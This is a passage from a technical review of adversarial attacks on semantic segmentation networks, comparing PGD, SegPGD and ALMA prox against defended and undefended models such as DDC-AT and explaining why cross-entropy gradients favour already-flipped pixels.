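The black-box results should have caused more concern, because at two steps the black-box attack was stronger than the white-box one. Xu and colleagues attacked each PSPNet with perturbations made on adversarially trained DeepLabv3 networks. On Pascal VOC, these two-step perturbations cut DDC-AT to 61.5%, while perturbations computed on the model itself left it at 75.6%. For the baseline, the figures were 56.5% and 68.1%. An attacker with full access to a model can also use a substitute, so the two-step white-box figures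 overstated robustness by at least 12 to 14 points, and the model's own gradients were evidently a poor guide to its weaknesses. At four and six steps the white-box attack was stronger, and Xu and colleagues interpreted the black-box results as a sign of strong transfer between models. Later tests with longer attacks and different losses found DDC-AT far less robust than these results suggested.

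## 2022: Longer attacks expose the models, and why classifier attacks stall

Xu and colleagues had tested DDC-AT with attacks of at most 20 steps. In *SegPGD*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) attacked the published DDC-AT models for up to 100 steps. On Pascal VOC at 8/255, the DDC-AT PSPNet's mIoU fell from 28.46% under 10 steps of PGD to 10.51% under 100 steps. They also trained their own PSPNet on PGD examples, and its mIoU on Cityscapes fell further, from 28.79% to 3.95%.

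The retest mainly changed the number of attack steps. It still used cross-entropy, a radius of 0.03 and a step size of 0.01, but started from a random point within the radius instead of the clean image. The table gives the mIoU of PSPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone. The number after each training method is the number of attack steps used during training. SegPGD is the researchers' own attack, a version of PGD that at first gives more weight to pixels it has not yet flipped.

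| Training | VOC clean | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps | Cityscapes clean | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.64 | 5.21 | 4.09 | 3.37 | 73.98 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| DDC-AT, 3 | 75.89 | 28.46 | 19.03 | 10.51 | 71.86 | 24.40 | 20.90 | 12.97 |
| PGD, 3 | 74.51 | 20.04 | 17.34 | 13.89 | 71.28 | 28.79 | 17.30 | 3.95 |
| SegPGD, 3 | 75.38 | 26.60 | 20.69 | 14.49 | 71.01 | 33.52 | 25.23 | 13.04 |
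| PGD, 7 | 74.99 | 21.79 | 19.39 | 16.97 | 69.85 | 26.00 | 24.75 | 22.80 |
| SegPGD, 7 | 74.45 | 25.73 | 22.05 | 19.23 | 70.21 | 27.13 | 25.56 | 23.13 |

Lengthening the attack from 10 steps to 100 reverses the ranking of the models on both Pascal VOC and Cityscapes, so a researcher who stopped at 10 steps would have picked the wrong one. On Pascal VOC, DDC-AT leads plain three-step adversarial training by 8.4 points under 10 steps but trails it by 3.4 points under 100. On Cityscapes, it trails by 4.4 points under 10 steps but leads by 9.0 under 100.

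These results also contradict the plateau that Xu and colleagues reported beyond six steps. In the retest, DDC-AT lost 9.4 points on Pascal VOC between 10 and 20 steps. The random start may account for some of the difference. The model's mIoU fell from 14.30% at 40 steps to 10.51% at 100 and had not levelled off, so its true robust mIoU may be well below 10.51%.

With steps of 0.01, PGD can move a colour value from its original level to the edge of the allowed range in three steps, and from one edge to the other in six. The remaining steps can only improve the combination of changes within that range, not make the perturbation larger.

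Other attacks borrowed from classification made the same models look much more robust. DeepFool left DDC-AT with 67.76% on Pascal VOC, not far below its clean score, and the attack of Carlini and Wagner left it with 39.73%. Both methods normally look for a small perturbation instead of using the whole of a fixed radius, so these figures are not strictly comparable with those for PGD. FGSM used the same radius as PGD, so its results can be compared fairly. It left the three-step PGD model with 57.5% on Cityscapes, where 100 steps of PGD left 3.95%. Even the undefended PSPNet kept 43.76% under FGSM, compared with 0.27% under the long attack.

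### Training on stronger attacks

Gu and colleagues argued that a better attack should also produce better training examples, so they trained new models with SegPGD instead of PGD. As in the earlier work, half of each batch was clean and half was attacked. Under 100 steps of PGD, the models trained with seven steps of SegPGD scored 19.23% on Pascal VOC and 23.13% on Cityscapes.

SegPGD accounts for only part of the improvement. On Cityscapes, replacing plain PGD with SegPGD raised mIoU from 3.95% to 13.04% with three training steps. Increasing plain PGD from three steps to seven raised it to 22.80%, and switching to SegPGD at seven steps added only 0.33 points. On Pascal VOC, SegPGD added 0.6 points with three training steps and 2.3 with seven. The scores are averages over two training runs, and Xu and colleagues had found standard deviations of 3 to 4 points between runs of similar models,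 so the smaller gains could easily be chance.

A short test would have hidden the benefit of training with longer attacks. Under a 10-step attack on Cityscapes, the model trained with three steps of PGD scores 28.79%, and the one trained with seven scores 26.00%. Under 100 steps, the seven-step model leads by almost 19 points. It loses only 3.2 points between the two tests, as one would expect of a model with some real robustness, although an attack with a different loss might lower its score further.

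Gu and colleagues ran such an attack on Pascal VOC. Under 100 steps of SegPGD, the models trained with SegPGD kept 10.34% (three training steps) and 17.03% (seven), while those trained with plain PGD kept 9.67% and 16.20%. The advantage of SegPGD training was less than one point in both cases.

Their transfer tests suggest that the scores for DeepLabv3 were also too high. A DeepLabv3 trained with three steps of SegPGD had 18.24% mIoU on Pascal VOC under 100 steps of PGD. Perturbations made by running the same attack on an adversarially trained PSPNet reduced the DeepLabv3 model to 16.94%, and those made on PSPNet with SegPGD reduced it to 13.43%. Gu and colleagues presented these results as evidence of robustness because the other DeepLabv3 models did worse. But as with DDC-AT's two-step scores, the stronger transfer attack shows that the white-box score was too high, here by at least 4.8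 points even after 100 steps.

Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Robust Semantic Segmentation*, the first version of their paper on reliable evaluation, also suspected that robustness had been overestimated. They could not attack the SegPGD-trained models, which were not available, but they noted that even by the published figures, seven-step SegPGD training had gained less than 14 points of mIoU over ordinary training. Their own undefended model, which had a different architecture, had no correct pixels left at 4/255 under their stronger set of attacks. The undefended PSPNet of Gu and colleagues still had 3.37% at twice that radius. The remainder is small, but an attack that does not fully break an undefended model has probably missed more on a defended one.

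### One condition for every pixel

Part of the reason why segmentation needs longer attacks is the number of predictions an attacker has to change. Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed (2022), in *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation*, wrote the search for the smallest perturbation as follows:

minimise ‖δ‖∞ such that argmax_k f(x + δ)_{k,i} ≠ y_i for every pixel i = 1, …, d

Here f(x + δ)_{k,i} is the score of class k at pixel i, and y_i is that pixel's correct class. The attacked image must also be valid, with all colour values between 0 and 1. For a classifier, d is 1. A full Cityscapes image has 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, so a single perturbation has to meet 2,097,152 conditions.

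A larger image gives the attacker more colour values to adjust, but not in proportion to the number of labels a segmentation attack has to change. An attack on a classifier that takes images of 224 by 224 pixels can adjust 150,528 colour values to change one label. An attack on a segmentation model has three colour values for each label, and changing them also affects the labels of neighbouring pixels.

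DAG had already shown that a single perturbation can change the predicted label of nearly every pixel, so the conditions are compatible. But many classification attacks rely on there being only one condition.

The attack of Carlini and Wagner is a penalty method. It minimises a sum of the form

size(δ) + c · g(x + δ)

where g is positive as long as the classifier still gives the correct label, and c sets how much the attack cares about fooling the classifier compared with keeping the perturbation small. Nobody knows the right value of c in advance, so the attack finds it by binary search. If a run fails, c goes up, and if it succeeds, c comes down. This works because there is one weight to set and one yes-or-no answer to set it by. In segmentation, some pixels flip easily and others resist, so each condition needs its own weight. A binary search cannot set two million weights, since the failure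 of a run does not show which of them to raise. Rony and colleagues concluded that methods of this type cannot handle several conditions.

DeepFool and FAB, the component of AutoAttack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation, approximate the boundary between two classes as a flat surface near the current image, then use a simple formula to find the nearest point on that surface. A segmentation model has a separate boundary for every pixel, so the attack would have to find the nearest point that lies beyond millions of surfaces at once, and no comparable formula exists for that. Rony et al. therefore left both methods out of their benchmark. Xu et al. and Gu et al. did run DeepFool on segmentation models, with the weak results already described.

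FGSM needs no such adaptation, since it uses only the gradient of a loss, and the loss can be an average over pixels. Its single step relies on the network behaving almost linearly over the whole radius. For a classifier, an error in this approximation matters only if it leaves the image with its correct label. In segmentation, the approximation has to hold for every pixel, and FGSM has no second step to attack the pixels it missed. Researchers have developed several refined single-step methods for training robust classifiers with little compute, but according to Gu and colleagues, these work poorly for segmentation because one step does not produce images that fool the model thoroughly enough.

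PGD also runs on a segmentation model without modification. It replaces the millions of conditions with one number, the average cross-entropy, and raises that number. The second difficulty is that this average can rise without many more pixels being flipped.

### Memory and time

Longer attacks were not an easy remedy because each step takes a lot of memory. Computing a gradient requires keeping the network's intermediate results in memory, and a segmentation network produces many of them. Rony and colleagues needed about 22 GiB for one gradient through HRNetV2, a network that keeps its features at high resolution, on a full-size Cityscapes image. Several larger networks needed more than the 40 GB on the team's graphics processors, so the team left them out of the Cityscapes experiments.

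They also recorded running times. One of their versions of PGD computed 520 gradients per image, which took 26.4 seconds on Pascal VOC and 171.9 seconds on Cityscapes with DeepLabV3+, a successor to DeepLabv3. At the Cityscapes rate of about a third of a second per gradient, a three-step attack on the 500 validation images takes about 8 minutes, a 100-step attack more than four and a half hours, and the full 520 gradients about a day. Attacks of 100 to 1,000 steps on classifiers take at most a few seconds per image.

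The extra computing time is a bigger problem in training, where the attack runs again at every update. Gu and colleagues cite estimates that adversarial training of classifiers already takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training. This probably explains why DDC-AT used three attack steps in training, and why Gu and colleagues used no more than seven for their own models even though they knew such short attacks were weak.

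### How flipped pixels take over the gradient

Gu and colleagues located the second difficulty by splitting the loss into two parts. Let N be the number of pixels and L_i the cross-entropy at pixel i:

L = (1/N) · Σ L_i over correct pixels + (1/N) · Σ L_i over flipped pixels

An attack can flip more pixels only by raising the loss in the first sum. The second sum covers pixels that are already wrong, so raising their loss does no more damage. But cross-entropy is large where the model is wrong. A correct pixel with p_y = 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, while a flipped pixel with p_y = 0.01 has a loss of 4.61. When Gu and colleagues plotted the two sums during an attack on an adversarially trained PSPNet, flipped pixels made up most of the total loss.

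PGD follows the gradient, however, and a large loss need not have a large gradient. Croce and colleagues settled this point in 2023 with a short calculation. In terms of the scores u_1, …, u_K at one pixel, cross-entropy is

L = −log p_y = −u_y + log(exp(u_1) + … + exp(u_K))

Differentiating the logarithm with respect to a score u_t gives the softmax probability p_t. The term −u_y contributes −1 for the correct class and nothing for the others. The gradient g therefore has the entries

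∂L/∂u_y = −(1 − p_y) and ∂L/∂u_t = p_t for every wrong class t

In the earlier example, scores of 4, 2 and 1 gave probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If the first class is correct, the gradient is (−0.16, 0.11, 0.04), with a length of 0.20. If the third class is correct, the pixel is already misclassified and the gradient is (0.84, 0.11, −0.96), with a length of 1.28. The prediction is the same in both cases, but the pixel has more than six times as much influence when the prediction is wrong.

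In general, the squared length is

‖g‖² = (1 − p_y)² + Σ p_t² over the wrong classes

The probabilities of the K − 1 wrong classes add up to 1 − p_y. For a given total, the sum of their squares is smallest when all of them are equal, and it is then (1 − p_y)²/(K − 1). It is also no larger than 1 − p_y, because squaring a number between 0 and 1 cannot increase it. Croce and colleagues thus obtained

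K/(K − 1) · (1 − p_y)² ≤ ‖g‖² ≤ (1 − p_y) + (1 − p_y)²

Both bounds rise steadily as p_y falls to 0. The upper one can be tightened, since the squares of non-negative numbers never add up to more than the square of their sum. This gives a simpler statement for any number of classes:

1 − p_y ≤ ‖g‖ ≤ √2 · (1 − p_y)

The length of the gradient is therefore between 1 and 1.41 times the total probability that the model assigns to the wrong classes. It is close to zero for pixels that the model confidently classifies correctly, and largest for pixels that it confidently misclassifies.

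With two classes, the lower bound of Croce and colleagues is exact, and the gradient's length is √2 · (1 − p_y). A correct pixel at p_y = 0.9 then has a gradient of length 0.14, and a flipped pixel at p_y = 0.01 has one of length 1.40. If an image contains equal numbers of these two kinds of pixel, the flipped pixels supply 1.40/(1.40 + 0.14), or about 91%, of the summed lengths. For any number of classes, the bounds put this share between 87% and 94%.

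The imbalance can exist before the attack has flipped any pixels, because models misclassify some pixels in clean images too. Suppose a two-class model is right on 95% of pixels, with p_y = 0.99, and wrong on the other 5%, with p_y = 0.1. The wrong pixels account for 83% of the summed lengths at the first step.

This problem doesn't arise when PGD attacks a classifier, because the attack has succeeded once the single label is wrong. Cross-entropy's weakness there is that its gradient vanishes when the classifier is very confident in the correct label. A segmentation attack can suffer from both problems in the same image. Matyasko and colleagues wrote in 2026 that PGD with cross-entropy has trouble changing high-confidence pixels and puts too much emphasis on low-confidence ones.

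### A rising loss without more damage

An attack that only raises average cross-entropy can often increase the loss more at pixels that are already misclassified than at correct ones. Lowering the true-class probability p_y from 0.01 to 0.001 at a misclassified pixel adds 2.30 to the summed loss but changes no prediction. With two classes, lowering p_y from 0.9 to 0.49 flips a correct pixel but adds only 0.61.

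The loss can even rise while the segmentation improves. Suppose one step of an attack on a two-class model lowers p_y from 0.01 to 0.001 at one misclassified pixel and raises it from 0.45 to 0.55 at another. The second pixel is now classified correctly and its loss has fallen by 0.20, but the summed loss of the two pixels has risen by 2.10. Gu and colleagues therefore stopped using the loss to judge whether an attack had converged and measured the share of misclassified pixels instead.

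This also weakens two safeguards that help in classification. APGD reduces its step size when the loss stops rising, and evaluators often keep the highest-loss image from a run. If most of the increase in loss comes from pixels that are already misclassified, APGD may not reduce its step size even when no more pixels are changing class, and the highest-loss image may not have the most wrong pixels.

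### From the scores back to the image

The figure of 91% describes gradients with respect to the scores, but an attacker changes the image. By the chain rule, the gradient that PGD uses is

∇ₓL = (1/N) · Σ J_iᵀ g_i over all pixels i

Here g_i is the gradient with respect to the scores at pixel i, and the matrix J_i describes how those scores respond to each colour value. The influence of a flipped pixel depends on the network as well as on p_y. If the scores at that pixel barely respond to the image, the pixel contributes little, however large g_i is. Contributions from different pixels can also cancel, which Croce and colleagues mention as a separate obstacle to the attack. The bounds show that cross-entropy favours flipped pixels, but they don't show how much those pixels dominate in a particular network.

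PGD then keeps only the sign of the sum for each colour value. Suppose a colour value affects one correct and one flipped pixel equally strongly but in opposite directions, and their gradients have lengths 0.14 and 1.40, respectively. The flipped pixel determines the sign, so the colour value moves a full step in the direction that makes the correct pixel harder to flip. Correct pixels determine the direction only where flipped pixels have little influence or cancel each other out. According to Gu and colleagues, this is why PGD needs so many steps, since the small gains on correct pixels have to accumulate until those pixels flip.

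For some models at least, PGD with cross-entropy settles on a weaker perturbation than PGD with the SegPGD weighting of the pixels. On the PSPNet trained with three steps of PGD on Pascal VOC, 100 attack steps with cross-entropy left 13.89% mIoU, while 100 steps with the SegPGD weighting left 9.67%. If cross-entropy only slowed the attack down, the difference should be small after that many steps. On the model trained with seven steps, it was only 0.8 points.

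Rony and colleagues found a larger effect of the loss on ordinary models. They ran PGD for 40 steps at each of 13 radii, chosen by binary search, to find the smallest radius at which it could make the model misclassify 99% of the labelled pixels. They tested both cross-entropy and the AutoAttack loss that uses ratios of score differences. The table gives the median radius in units of 1/255. "None" means that, on at least half of the images, the attack failed at every radius tried. SegFormer is a transformer, tested here in a small version (B0) and a larger one (B3).

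| Model | Dataset | Cross-entropy | Score-difference loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+ (ResNet-50) | Pascal VOC | 80.10 | 7.22 |
| HRNetV2 | Pascal VOC | 152.08 | 11.11 |
| DeepLabV3+ (ResNet-50) | Cityscapes | None | 17.75 |
| HRNetV2 | Cityscapes | None | 13.29 |
| SegFormer B0 | Cityscapes | 9.31 | 23.53 |
| SegFormer B3 | Cityscapes | None | 84.22 |

PGD with cross-entropy loss failed on most Cityscapes images for three of the four models, even when it could change colour values by almost their entire range. That is enough to replace the photograph with a different picture. By the criteria of Athalye and colleagues, such a failure points to a fault in the attack and is not evidence of robustness. Changing the loss reduced the median radius to 17.75/255 or less for two of these models. SegFormer B0 is an exception, since its median was lower with cross-entropy.

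Longer runs did not always help in these experiments. On Pascal VOC, Rony and colleagues divided the 40 steps among four runs of 10, each from a new random start. With cross-entropy, the median radius for DeepLabV3+ was 24.90/255 for the four short runs and 80.10/255 for the single long one. The later steps of a long run may have mostly raised the loss of pixels that were already flipped, which would explain the gap, though the random starts may have helped as well. This result does not contradict the retest of DDC-AT, which measured mIoU at a fixed radius. Making the last few pixels wrong is a stricter requirement, and those pixels have the least influence on the average loss.

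The same loss works far better in a targeted attack, which lowers −log p_t, where p_t is the probability of the target label. The gradient's length is between 1 − p_t and √2 · (1 − p_t). It shrinks to zero as p_t approaches 1, so pixels that already have the target label gradually drop out of the sum. In an untargeted attack, pixels that are already misclassified gain influence instead.

In the tests by Rony and colleagues, targeted 40-step PGD with cross-entropy succeeded on DeepLabV3+ at a median radius of 0.37/255 on Pascal VOC and 3.49/255 on Cityscapes. The untargeted version had needed 80.10/255 on Cityscapes and had mostly failed. The targets were easy, though. On Pascal VOC the target was background everywhere, which is the most common label, and on Cityscapes it was a smoothed map of the most frequent label at each position, so many pixels may have had the target label from the start.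 The comparison therefore supports the gradient explanation but does not separate the effect of the gradients from that of the choice of target.

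## 2022 and 2023: Finding the smallest perturbation that flips 99% of pixels

Rony and colleagues presented an attack called ALMA prox at the CVPR conference in 2023. It looks for the smallest perturbation that makes a model misclassify 99% of an image's labelled pixels. Because a binary search cannot set two million penalty weights, ALMA prox adjusts them as it runs, raising the weight of a pixel that hasn't flipped and lowering it once the pixel has. On four ordinary Cityscapes models, the perturbations it found averaged between 0.26/255 and 0.41/255, less than half of one step of 8-bit colour.

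### What the 99% criterion measures

Matyasko and Chau (2021) pointed out in *PDPGD*, a paper on attacking classifiers, that PGD has to be rerun for every radius of interest. A search for the smallest perturbation needs only one run, and Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) noted in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* that this run gives a classifier's accuracy at any radius. For segmentation, the run gives the share of images on which the model still classifies more than 1% of pixels correctly at each radius.

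Rony and colleagues admit that any threshold is arbitrary. They chose 99%, the figure in DAG's published code, because a segmentation that is wrong almost everywhere is a failure even if a few pixels are still labeled correctly. They decided against mIoU because it gives small regions a lot of weight and does not show how many of the pixel constraints the attack has met.

A different limitation of average accuracy is that it can hide total failures on individual images. An attack that leaves a model with 50% accuracy may have flipped every pixel in half of the images and none in the others, or half of the pixels in every image. Under the 99% criterion, the model withstands the attack on 50% of images in the first case and on all of them in the second.

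This measure also misses a lot of damage, since a model that gets 98% of the pixels wrong in every image still counts as having withstood the attack. Even a successful attack can leave an object correctly labeled, because 1% of a full Cityscapes image is about 21,000 pixels, a block of 145 by 145 that could hold a pedestrian.

### How ALMA prox works

The work started from ALMA, an attack on classifiers introduced in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020). Like Carlini and Wagner's attack, ALMA minimizes the perturbation's size plus a penalty, but it changes the penalty's weight during the run. This weight, the multiplier μ, rises while the classifier still gives the correct label and falls once the label is wrong. A second number, ρ, sets how steeply the penalty grows, and ALMA raises ρ if the attack stops making progress.

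Textbook versions of this method finish a minimisation before updating the multiplier. ALMA updates it at every step, which saves time but makes the multiplier fluctuate, so the attack smooths it with a moving average. On one handwritten digit, this smoothing reduced the Euclidean length of the final perturbation from 2.13 to 1.71.

To extend ALMA to segmentation, Rony and colleagues first needed a number that tells the attack how far each pixel is from flipping. They used a scaled difference of scores:

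d_i = (score of the correct class − highest score of a wrong class) / (highest score − third-highest score)

d_i is positive for a correct pixel and negative for a flipped one. With scores of 4, 2 and 1, it is (4 − 2)/(4 − 1) = 0.67 if the first class is correct, and −0.67 if the second is. Multiplying all the scores by a positive constant leaves d_i unchanged, as with the related loss in AutoAttack.

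Each pixel then gets its own penalty, with its own μ_i and ρ_i. The attack minimises

‖δ‖∞ + Σ P(d_i, ρ_i, μ_i)

where the penalty is steep for correct pixels and flattens out for flipped ones:

P(d, ρ, μ) = μd + μρd² + ρ²d³/6 if d ≥ 0

P(d, ρ, μ) = μd / (1 − max(1, ρ)·d) if d < 0

The slope of P determines how strongly a pixel influences the change to the image. At the starting values of μ = 1 and ρ = 0.01, the slope is 1.01 for the correct pixel (d = 0.67) and 0.36 for the flipped pixel (d = −0.67). In the example, d is equally sensitive to the scores at both pixels, so the flipped pixel has about a third as much influence as the correct one. With cross-entropy, the flipped pixel would have about six times as much influence as the correct one.

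The slope, after smoothing, also becomes the next value of μ_i. A pixel therefore keeps losing weight while it stays flipped and starts to regain it if it returns to its correct class.

Some pixels may never flip, and their multipliers would go on rising and enlarge the perturbation for nothing. Since the attack needs only 99% of the pixels, it can afford to give up on the rest. At each step it ranks the pixels by d_i and leaves out the hardest ones. The share it leaves out grows evenly, from none at the first step to 1% at the last:

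share left out at step t of N = 1% · (t − 1)/(N − 1)

The attack ranks the pixels again each time, so a pixel that becomes easier can be included again. This technique made little difference on DeepLabV3+ on Cityscapes, the only model on which Rony and colleagues tested its effect.

A further adjustment balances the pixels as a group against the size of the perturbation. The attack multiplies every d_i by a common factor w, which starts at 1 and stays between 0.1 and 1. After each step it updates the factor as follows:

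w ← w / (1 − 0.02) if fewer than 99% of the pixels are flipped

w ← w / (1 + 0.02) otherwise

Once the attack succeeds, w falls by about 2% per step. The penalties then count for less, so the perturbation can shrink. If it shrinks so far that it flips fewer than 99% of the pixels, w rises again.

### Shrinking the largest change

The remaining difficulty is the term ‖δ‖∞, which depends only on the largest entry of the perturbation. Its gradient acts on that single colour value and jumps to another as soon as a different value becomes the largest. ALMA prox avoids using this gradient by splitting every step in two. It first moves the perturbation along the gradient of the penalties, to a point δ′. A proximal step then replaces δ′ with a nearby perturbation p whose largest entry is smaller:

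minimise ½‖p − δ′‖² + λ‖p‖∞, with all colours of x + p between 0 and 1

Here λ is the step size. Although p has millions of entries, the only unknown is β, the cap on their size. For a given β, the closest p is δ′ with every entry clipped to between −β and β and to the valid colours. For example, let δ′ have the entries 3, 1 and −1, and let λ be 1. Lowering the cap from 3 to β adds ½(3 − β)² to the distance term and reduces the size term by 3 − β. The best cap is 2, which gives p the entries 2, 1 and −1.

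The objective is convex in β and has a single minimum, which a ternary search can find. The search compares the objective at one third and two thirds of the current interval and discards the outer third next to the point with the higher value. It needs at most 29 rounds to locate β to within 0.00001 on the scale from 0 to 1. Each round requires only clipping, without running the network, so the proximal step adds little to the running time. Both halves of the step also scale the movement of each colour value according to the recent size of its gradient, as the Adam optimiser does.

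### Results against the adapted attacks

Rony and colleagues compared ALMA prox with DAG and several attacks that they adapted from classification. They ran PGD at a series of radii to search for the smallest perturbation. Two of the other attacks already search for the smallest perturbation of a classifier's input.

FMN, by Pintor and colleagues, changes the radius during the run. It shrinks the radius when the current image fools the classifier, enlarges it when the image does not, and takes a projected gradient step in between. The segmentation version averages the loss over the pixels and shrinks the radius only when 99% of them are flipped. It does not separately weight pixels that are hard to flip.

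PDPGD, from Matyasko and Chau, treats the search as a game between two players. One changes the image to lower a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the classification loss, and the other changes the weights. In the segmentation version, every pixel has its own weight, but these weights and the weight on the perturbation's size must add up to 1, so changing one affects all the others. When Rony and colleagues left out the hardest pixels, as in ALMA prox, the weights oscillated, so they ran PDPGD with every pixel included. They also object that PDPGD scales its gradient and proximal steps differently, which can lead to the wrong solution even on convex problems.

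ALMA prox, FMN and PDPGD each had 500 steps per image. The table gives the median size of the untargeted perturbations in units of 1/255, with the mean in brackets. A failed attack counts as a perturbation of size 255. PGD uses the score-difference loss, and DAG uses the larger of two step sizes.

| Attack | DeepLabV3+, VOC | DeepLabV3+, Cityscapes | SegFormer B3, Cityscapes | DDC-AT, VOC | DDC-AT, Cityscapes |
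|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 7.22 (26.42) | 17.75 (24.23) | 84.22 (102.80) | not run | not run |
| DAG | 5.69 (6.63) | 6.30 (7.51) | 8.83 (9.02) | 12.05 (25.96) | 16.99 (25.81) |
| FMN | 0.46 (38.34) | 1.97 (96.57) | 1.08 (6.42) | 1.28 (75.66) | 37.54 (128.67) |
| PDPGD | 0.73 (1.77) | 1.06 (2.82) | 1.39 (3.05) | 3.53 (11.86) | 43.61 (58.10) |
| ALMA prox | 0.32 (0.34) | 0.24 (0.26) | 0.33 (0.33) | 0.78 (2.17) | 0.81 (1.01) |

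FMN often finds either a tiny perturbation or none. On DeepLabV3+ for Cityscapes, it succeeded below 2/255 on about half of the images and failed on about 35%, which explains its low median and high mean. ALMA prox succeeded on every image with a perturbation smaller than 0.55/255. DAG needed 8/255 to succeed on about three quarters of the images and 24/255 to succeed on 99%, but it was much faster, taking 19.5 seconds per image compared with 161.9 for ALMA prox.

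On Cityscapes, ALMA prox needs a mean perturbation of less than 1/255 for the four ordinary models. The paper's headline claim is that this holds for all models, but the mean for the DDC-AT model is slightly higher, at 1.01/255, although its median is 0.81/255.

The DDC-AT result is still the more damaging one, because that model had trained on perturbations of almost 8/255. Its figures are not strictly comparable with those of the ordinary models, because it is a DeepLabv3 and takes Cityscapes images at half resolution. But with a mean of 1.01, the attack can have failed on at most one of the 500 validation images, so on practically every street scene a perturbation far smaller than the training limit makes the model misclassify almost every pixel.

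Rony and colleagues also compared their results with those of Arnab and colleagues, whose models kept an mIoU of around 50% at 1/255. Under ALMA prox, DeepLabV3+ kept an mIoU of only 2.1% at 0.55/255. The models and image sizes differ, but the attacks do too, and the iterative attack used by Arnab and colleagues took only two steps at 1/255.

In targeted attacks, how far ALMA prox leads depends on the target. On Pascal VOC, where the target was background everywhere, the median perturbation for DeepLabV3+ was 0.25/255 with ALMA prox and 0.28/255 with PDPGD. On Cityscapes, where the target was a typical street layout, the median was 1.15/255 with ALMA prox and 14.51/255 with PDPGD. Against DDC-AT on Cityscapes, ALMA prox needed 3.64/255, while FMN and PDPGD failed on every image.

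Saving the attacked Cityscapes image in 8-bit colour would erase a perturbation of 0.24/255, because every value would round back to the original. Rony and colleagues acknowledge that neither ALMA prox nor the other attacks they compared produce valid 8-bit images. The results show how sensitive the models are, but an attacker who has to supply an ordinary image file would need a larger perturbation.

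### Much weaker against robust models

Croce and colleagues compared ALMA prox with APGD on 160 Pascal VOC images, using a UPerNet with a modern convolutional backbone. APGD used a masked cross-entropy, which ignores pixels that are already flipped. The two attacks did about equally well on an ordinarily trained UPerNet, but on an adversarially trained version, 77% of the images still withstood ALMA prox at 32/255 and none withstood APGD.

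Croce and colleagues normally measure accuracy at a fixed radius, and they say this setting is not comparable to searching for the smallest perturbation. For this test, however, they adopted the 99% criterion used for ALMA prox, and ALMA prox still did worse than APGD, despite running for 500 steps against APGD's 300. APGD did have the advantage of knowing the radius in advance. It also needs a new run for each radius, while ALMA prox has to find the right size in a single run.

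The default settings may also have contributed. ALMA prox begins with steps of roughly 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 and ends with steps of 0.0001. Even at the initial step size, moving a colour value by 32/255 takes about 125 steps in the same direction. Steps of this size suit ordinary models, which fail below 1/255, but may be too small for a model that fails only under much larger perturbations.

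The models that ALMA prox broke are still vulnerable despite this weakness. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) notes, for classifiers, that the distance such an attack finds is an upper bound on the smallest distance that would fool the model. A small distance therefore proves that the model is vulnerable, but a large one may only mean that the search went badly, as it did on the robust UPerNet.

In *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, Halmosi and Jelasity (2023) independently tested ALMA prox, DAG and PDPGD on several versions of PSPNet for Cityscapes, and found that ALMA prox also fails on less robust models. In one example, it flipped 99.18% of an ordinary model's pixels with a perturbation of 0.28/255. But on the DDC-AT version and another model trained on half clean and half attacked images, it failed to flip 99% of pixels with a perturbation of any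 size for a significant share of the images. DAG, usually the weaker attack, did best on both models.

ALMA prox flipped 99% of pixels on the PSPNets trained entirely on attacked images, though with large perturbations. These models were more robust overall, so its failures on the PSPNets trained on half-clean batches are weak evidence of robustness. Halmosi and Jelasity suspect that half-clean training obfuscates the gradients in a way that disturbs ALMA prox more than DAG. But ALMA prox almost never failed on the DDC-AT DeepLabv3, which suggests that the architecture matters as well.

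On DeepLabv3 for Cityscapes, Halmosi and colleagues later found the reverse of this pattern at a radius of 8/255. ALMA prox cut the image-wise mIoU of the DDC-AT model, which was trained on an equal mix of clean and attacked images, from 49.63% to 1.35%. It cut that of a model trained only on PGD examples from 33.37% to just 30.86%, while the best single attack cut it to 17.15%. They had to clip ALMA prox's perturbations to the radius, which puts it at a disadvantage when success requires a larger perturbation.

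For their own minimum-perturbation test, Halmosi and Jelasity kept the smallest successful perturbation that any of the three attacks found for each image. This tightens the bound in the same way as keeping the most damaging result at a fixed radius. Later comparisons have tended to fix the radius instead. For example, the 2026 comparison by Matyasko, who had devised PDPGD, and colleagues covers six attacks, all with a fixed radius.

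## 2022 to 2026: Losses that steer the attack to pixels not yet flipped

Between 2022 and 2026, researchers proposed five losses to replace cross-entropy in attacks at a fixed radius. All five keep the direction of the cross-entropy gradient at each pixel and multiply its length by a weight w:

gradient at a pixel = w · gradient of −log p_y

Plain cross-entropy gives every pixel the same weight (w = 1), which lets flipped pixels dominate each step. The five losses differ mainly in how much weight a pixel keeps after it has flipped. The attack wastes steps on flipped pixels if they keep too much weight, but they may return to the correct class if they keep too little.

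### SegPGD: a weight that grows during the attack

In SegPGD, Gu and colleagues split the average loss over the N pixels into two sums and weight them differently:

L = (1 − λ)/N · Σ L_i over correct pixels + λ/N · Σ L_i over flipped pixels

The number λ rises with the step t of an attack that runs for T steps:

λ(t) = (t − 1)/(2T)

At the first step λ is 0, so only correct pixels count. Halfway through, it is about 0.25, and at the last step it is just under 0.5, which gives the two groups almost equal weight. The early steps concentrate on flipping new pixels, and the later ones also keep flipped pixels from reverting. Gu and colleagues also tried logarithmic and exponential schedules, which worked about as well as the linear one.

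Single-step FGSM with λ = 0 isolates the effect of ignoring flipped pixels by leaving out those the model already gets wrong on the clean image. On Cityscapes, it lowered an ordinary PSPNet's mIoU to 38.53%, compared with 43.76% for plain FGSM. On an adversarially trained PSPNet, the difference was only about one point (56.53% against 57.50%).

The schedule depends on the step number, not on how much of the image has flipped. It also restores the influence of flipped pixels quickly. Suppose a two-class model has a correct pixel at p_y = 0.9 and a flipped one at p_y = 0.01. Under cross-entropy, the flipped pixel's gradient is about ten times as large, so its weighted gradient exceeds the correct pixel's once λ passes 0.09, less than a fifth of the way through the attack. A pixel that has just flipped also gets the same weight as one that the model misclassifies with near certainty, although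 the first is much more likely to flip back.

### Reversion, and the masked cross-entropy

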